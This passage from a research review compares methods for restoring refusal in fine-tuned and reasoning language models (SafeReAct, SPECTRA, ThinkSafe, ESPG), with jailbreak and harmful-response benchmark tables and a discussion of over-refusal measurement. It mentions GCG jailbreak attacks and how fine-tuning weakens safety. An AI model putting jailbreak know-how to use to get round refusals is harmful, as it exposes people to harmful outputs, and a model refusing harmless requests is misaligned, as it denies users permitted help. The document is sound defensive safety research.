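| GSM8K, accuracy | 94% | 86% | 81% | 94% |
| MATH-500, accuracy | 85% | 82% | 75% | 84% |
| **OpenThinker-7B** | | | | |
| JailbreakBench, harmful | 43% | 41% | 9% | 0% |
| AdvBench, harmful | 28% | 27% | 8% | 0% |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 93% | 85% | 79% | 91% |
| MATH-500, accuracy | 78% | 73% | 69% | 76% |

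SafeReAct nearly eliminates harmful answers in all four models and costs at most two points in mathematics. The researchers chose the pruning thresholds by their results on JailbreakBench, which flatters that benchmark slightly, but AdvBench gives the same picture. (AdvBench isn't entirely independent, because the safety dataset used in pruning came from it.)

It is less certain how much SafeChain reduces reasoning accuracy. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on SafeChain with different settings, and its MATH-500 accuracy rose slightly, from 90.2% to 91.5%. Safety also improved much less, with harmful answers on HarmBench falling only from 57% to 51%.

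SafeReAct only slightly increased refusals of harmless XSTest questions, from 2–3% to 3–4% in the models tested. But Li and colleagues counted refusals by phrase matching, which misses many of a reasoning model's refusals, so the true rates could be much higher.

The target activations come from a model that has been both pruned and given the reminder. SafeReAct may therefore work mainly by building the effect of a safety prompt into the weights. Using the unpruned model with the reminder as the target would separate the effect of the reminder from that of the pruning, but Li and colleagues report no such run. They do show that the model's activations grow more similar to the pruned model's as harmful answers disappear. Since the loss trains for that similarity, this result confirms that the training worked but not that it uncovered an older mechanism.

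#### Models with and without a chat parent

The four models in the table have different training histories. OpenThinker-7B comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a safety-trained chat model, so it already had a refusal mechanism before reasoning training. DeepSeek's three distilled models come from base models, so their "original safety mechanism" could only be whatever they learned from pretraining and R1's text.

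OpenThinker was not the easiest model to fix, though it should have been if easy repair depended on a mechanism surviving from a chat model. SafeReAct brought every model's harmful-response rate to 1% or less, SafeChain left the two 7B models at nearly the same rates, and circuit breakers worked only on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has no chat parent. SafeReAct's rates are too close to zero to show a modest difference between models, and the distilled models already refused most of these requests before the interventions. Even so, chat-stage safety training is evidently not necessary for an easy repair.

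### Amplifying a parent model's direction

In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) edited each model's weights directly, using the refusal direction of its parent. The models were fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance rather than reasoning, but they allow a clear before-and-after comparison. The parents were Llama-2-7B-chat and Gemma-2-9B-it, which the paper calls "base models" although both are safety-trained chat models.

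The researchers used Arditi and colleagues' method to select a refusal direction for each parent and each fine-tuned model. The selected layer or token position always differed between a parent and its fine-tuned versions. In Llama, the layer changed from 14 to 12 or 13, and the position changed from the last token of the prompt to the second- or fifth-last. In the medical Gemma model, the layer changed from 31 to 21, while in the finance version only the token position changed.

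They then tested which direction to use, and where, in the medical Llama model. For a vector $r$ and a weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream, the edit is

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top} W$$

The table shows how often the edited model complied with harmful requests under GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to the request.

| Direction | Edited at layer 13 | Edited at layer 14 |
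|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 31% |
| Parent's | 4% | 20% |
| Fine-tuned model's own | 25% | 27% |
| Difference between the two | 4% | 18% |

The parent model's refusal direction works best at the fine-tuned model's layer. The difference vector works equally well against this attack, but it led the model to answer 3% of plain harmful requests, all of which the model had previously refused.

#### Why the layer can move while the direction still works

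The selected layer can change without the mechanism moving. A refusal component written at layer 13 is normally still in the residual stream at layer 14, so several neighbouring layers may yield usable directions. The selection keeps only one, and it rejects any vector whose ablation changes the output on harmless prompts by more than 0.1 on a standard measure of divergence. Suppose layer 14 is slightly better than layer 13 in the parent, with a divergence of 0.09. If fine-tuning raises this to 0.11, the selection switches to layer 13. This explanation is less convincing for Gemma's move of ten layers.

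Chhabra and colleagues looked for the reason in the medical Llama model, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Harmful and harmless activations were less separated along both directions than in the parent model. On harmful prompts, layer 13 also wrote about a quarter less along each direction. Almost none of this drop came from layer 13's own weights, so it must originate in earlier layers, which pass on a weaker signal.

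Both directions had weakened about equally, so weakening doesn't explain why the parent's direction works better. The two differ in selectivity. At the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first word of its answer, the edit along the parent's direction acts much more strongly on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The edit along the fine-tuned model's own direction, which came from the fifth-last token, is only weakly selective. Zhao and colleagues found that activations nearer the user's instruction reflect harmfulness more than refusal, which may explain the difference. If so, the parent's direction may work better because of the token it came from rather than the model it came from. Injecting a direction taken from the fine-tuned model's own last token could test this.

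The formula also makes this repair more informative about persistence than ordinary steering. If $h = Wx$ is what the matrix writes, the edit changes the amount along $r$ to

$$r\cdot h' = (1 + \alpha\lVert r\rVert^2)\,(r\cdot h)$$

The edit multiplies what the layer already writes along the parent's direction, so it would have done nothing if fine-tuning had reduced that to zero. Ordinary steering could still have worked in that case. The edit's success and the surviving three quarters of the signal both suggest that fine-tuning weakened refusal here without removing it. However, this particular model still refused every plain AdvBench request, so a largely intact signal is unsurprising.

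#### Results and costs

The final method, SPECTRA, restricts the edit to the output directions most active on harmful prompts. The restriction is fairly loose, since it keeps between half and three quarters of the output directions. In the table, the first three columns show the share of harmful requests answered before and after the edit, and the last shows the change in refusals on 1,000 everyday instructions.

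| Fine-tuned model | Plain requests | With GCG | Requests in its own field | Harmless refused, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medicine | 0% → 0% | 31% → 6% | 28.8% → 11.6% | +0.2 |
| Llama-2, law | 0% → 0% | 66% → 43% | 17.0% → 6.5% | −0.8 |
| Llama-2, finance | 0% → 0% | 62% → 47% | 8.5% → 7.1% | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1% → 0% | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21% → 0% | 66% → 1% | 71.8% → 7.0% | +1.3 |

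Only the finance version of Gemma had lost many refusals of plain requests, and it improved the most. It also lost the most accuracy, falling from 91% to 86% on a test of yes/no questions and from 80.5% to 77% on one of textual inference. The comparison for the Llama models leaves out their parent models' results, so some of the improvement against GCG could be new protection rather than restored refusal. The everyday instructions are an easy test of over-refusal, because few of them look dangerous.

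### Refusals that the model writes itself

Lee and colleagues supposed that a reasoning model can still recognise harm but tends to follow instructions anyway. Their method, ThinkSafe, uses "refusal steering", which here means a written instruction rather than a vector. They tell a frozen copy of the model that the next prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, then collect its reasoning and answer. They use Llama Guard to discard unsafe outputs. They then fine-tune the model on the remaining outputs, with the instruction removed from the prompts, and on its ordinary responses to harmless prompts.

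Training a model on its own text should change it less than training it on a teacher's. Lee and colleagues prove a version of this. Let $a$ be the probability that the model's answer to a prompt passes the safety filter. Among all distributions that contain only passing answers, the closest to the original model in Kullback–Leibler divergence is the model's own distribution with the failing answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. Its divergence from the original is $-\log a$. For example, if a model refuses in two different ways with probabilities of 8% and 2% and otherwise complies, the closest safe distribution uses them 80% and 20% of the time, at a divergence of 2.3. The result holds only approximately for harmful prompts, because adding the refusal instruction can change these proportions.

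| Before → after ThinkSafe | HarmBench, harmful | XSTest, harmless refused | Average on four reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.7% → 28.7% | 1.2% → 2.0% | 64.9% → 64.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.2% → 9.6% | 0.8% → 2.8% | 74.5% → 77.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% → 9.1% | 0.4% → 1.2% | 76.1% → 78.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67.3% → 53.0% | 0.0% → 1.2% | 53.8% → 57.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57.0% → 40.2% | 1.2% → 0.4% | 69.2% → 69.6% |
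| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.3% → 27.1% | 0.4% → 1.6% | 67.7% → 67.6% |

Reasoning ability declines little. Over-refusal looks negligible on XSTest, but Ri and colleagues found a large increase when they tested ThinkSafe on Qwen3-8B with harmless requests that look more dangerous. A low XSTest figure is therefore weak evidence that ThinkSafe or SafeReAct avoids over-refusal.

The repair is weaker in DeepSeek's distilled models than in Qwen3 models of similar size. This would be expected if the distilled models had less refusal behavior to restore because they were not trained from a chat model. But Qwen3-8B also learned to reason by distillation, and the two families differ in many other ways.

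Two comparisons are evidence against the idea that the repair only draws out what a model already has. Lee and colleagues report a safety average that combines three harmful-response rates with the refusal rate on harmless questions, so lower is better. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's average fell by 8 points after training on its own refusals but by 14.3 points after training on text from Qwen3-1.7B. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, training on STAR-1, whose reasoning came from a larger model, lowered the average to 13.6%, compared with 19.1% for ThinkSafe. In both cases, outside text improved safety more but reduced reasoning ability somewhat.

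The written reasoning seems to matter too. When Lee and colleagues deleted the reasoning from the refusals but kept it in the harmless examples, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B ended with an average of 44.4%, no better than its 43.7% before repair. Since the average also counts needless refusals, this could mean more harmful answers or just more needless refusals.

### Rewarding safe answers to thirty prompts

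Latif and colleagues compared the stages of OLMo 3 and also proposed ESPG, a method for restoring refusal that combines evolution strategies with a guardrail prompt. They tested it on VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model that they say comes from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B.

In each round, they make 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights. The copies answer 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts, and a language model rewards them for declining the former and helping with the latter. The weights then move towards the copies that scored well, while a second term pulls them back towards their starting values:

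$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\hat g_t - \eta\lambda\,(\theta_t - \theta_{\text{start}})$$

Here $\hat g_t$ is the reward-weighted average of the random changes, $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull. During training, the model has a system prompt with an instruction to refuse harmful requests, so that there are some safe answers to reward. The model is tested without this prompt.

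The repair reduced the share of unsafe responses from 15.4% to 9.9% on 200 harmful requests with eight responses each, which is about the level of the parent model, Qwen2.5-3B (10.5%). Without the pull towards the starting weights, the rate was 13.8%. Mathematics accuracy fell from 93.0% to 92.5%.

ESPG trains the model without example refusals. It can only reinforce answers that slightly altered versions of the model already produce, so its results are better evidence of the model's existing abilities than results from fine-tuning on a teacher's text. The guardrail prompt weakens this evidence because it contains instructions to refuse. Training used 30 prompts but 90,000 generated responses, so the repair was larger than the prompt count suggests. The result comes from a single training run, and the same language model judged responses in both training and testing. Latif and colleagues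 acknowledge that over-refusal still needs a proper test.

### From easy repair to suppression

An easy repair is evidence of suppression only if the repair would have been less likely to succeed after removal. Write $S$ for a suppressed mechanism, $N$ for no mechanism and $R$ for a successful repair. Then

$$\frac{P(S\mid R)}{P(N\mid R)} = \frac{P(R\mid S)}{P(R\mid N)}\cdot\frac{P(S)}{P(N)}$$

Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely and the repair works on 95% of models with a suppressed mechanism. If it also works on 90% of models without one, a successful repair raises the probability of suppression only from 50% to 51%. If it works on just 20% of models without one, the probability rises to 83%.

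Nobody has measured that second rate for any of these four repairs. Li and colleagues come closest because they used models with no chat parent, but those models may have learned to refuse from R1. All the parent models in Chhabra and colleagues' study had safety training. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail on base models without safety training, but they don't report testing this. Latif and colleagues repaired only one model.

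Some evidence suggests the rate is high. Labunets taught a chat model to refuse a new topic using only 40 questions, and Kissane and colleagues got two base models to refuse most harmful requests by adding a single vector.

A proper control could train the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B on OpenThinker's reasoning data, with any refusals removed. Both would then get the same repair with different numbers of examples, starting with a handful. Small repairs matter because one that eliminates harmful responses in every model can't distinguish between them. If the model trained from the chat version needed far fewer examples, some of its original safety training must have survived. The base version might already refuse some requests, so this comparison would measure what chat training added, not whether refusal was ever completely absent.

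Lee and colleagues' distance, $-\log a$, could be used to make the comparison before any repair. A model that refuses a given request one time in ten is at a distance of 2.3 from always refusing it, and one that refuses one time in a million is at 13.8. "Suppressed" and "removed" would then be different ranges on the same scale.

A repaired model's refusal rate doesn't show which mechanism produces the refusals. Researchers could test this by ablating the chat parent's refusal direction in the repaired model. If the restored refusals disappeared, the repair would have reconnected the old mechanism, and if they remained, it would probably have built a new one. The test could use OpenThinker-7B after SafeReAct, but not a model repaired with SPECTRA, which builds the parent's direction into the repair.
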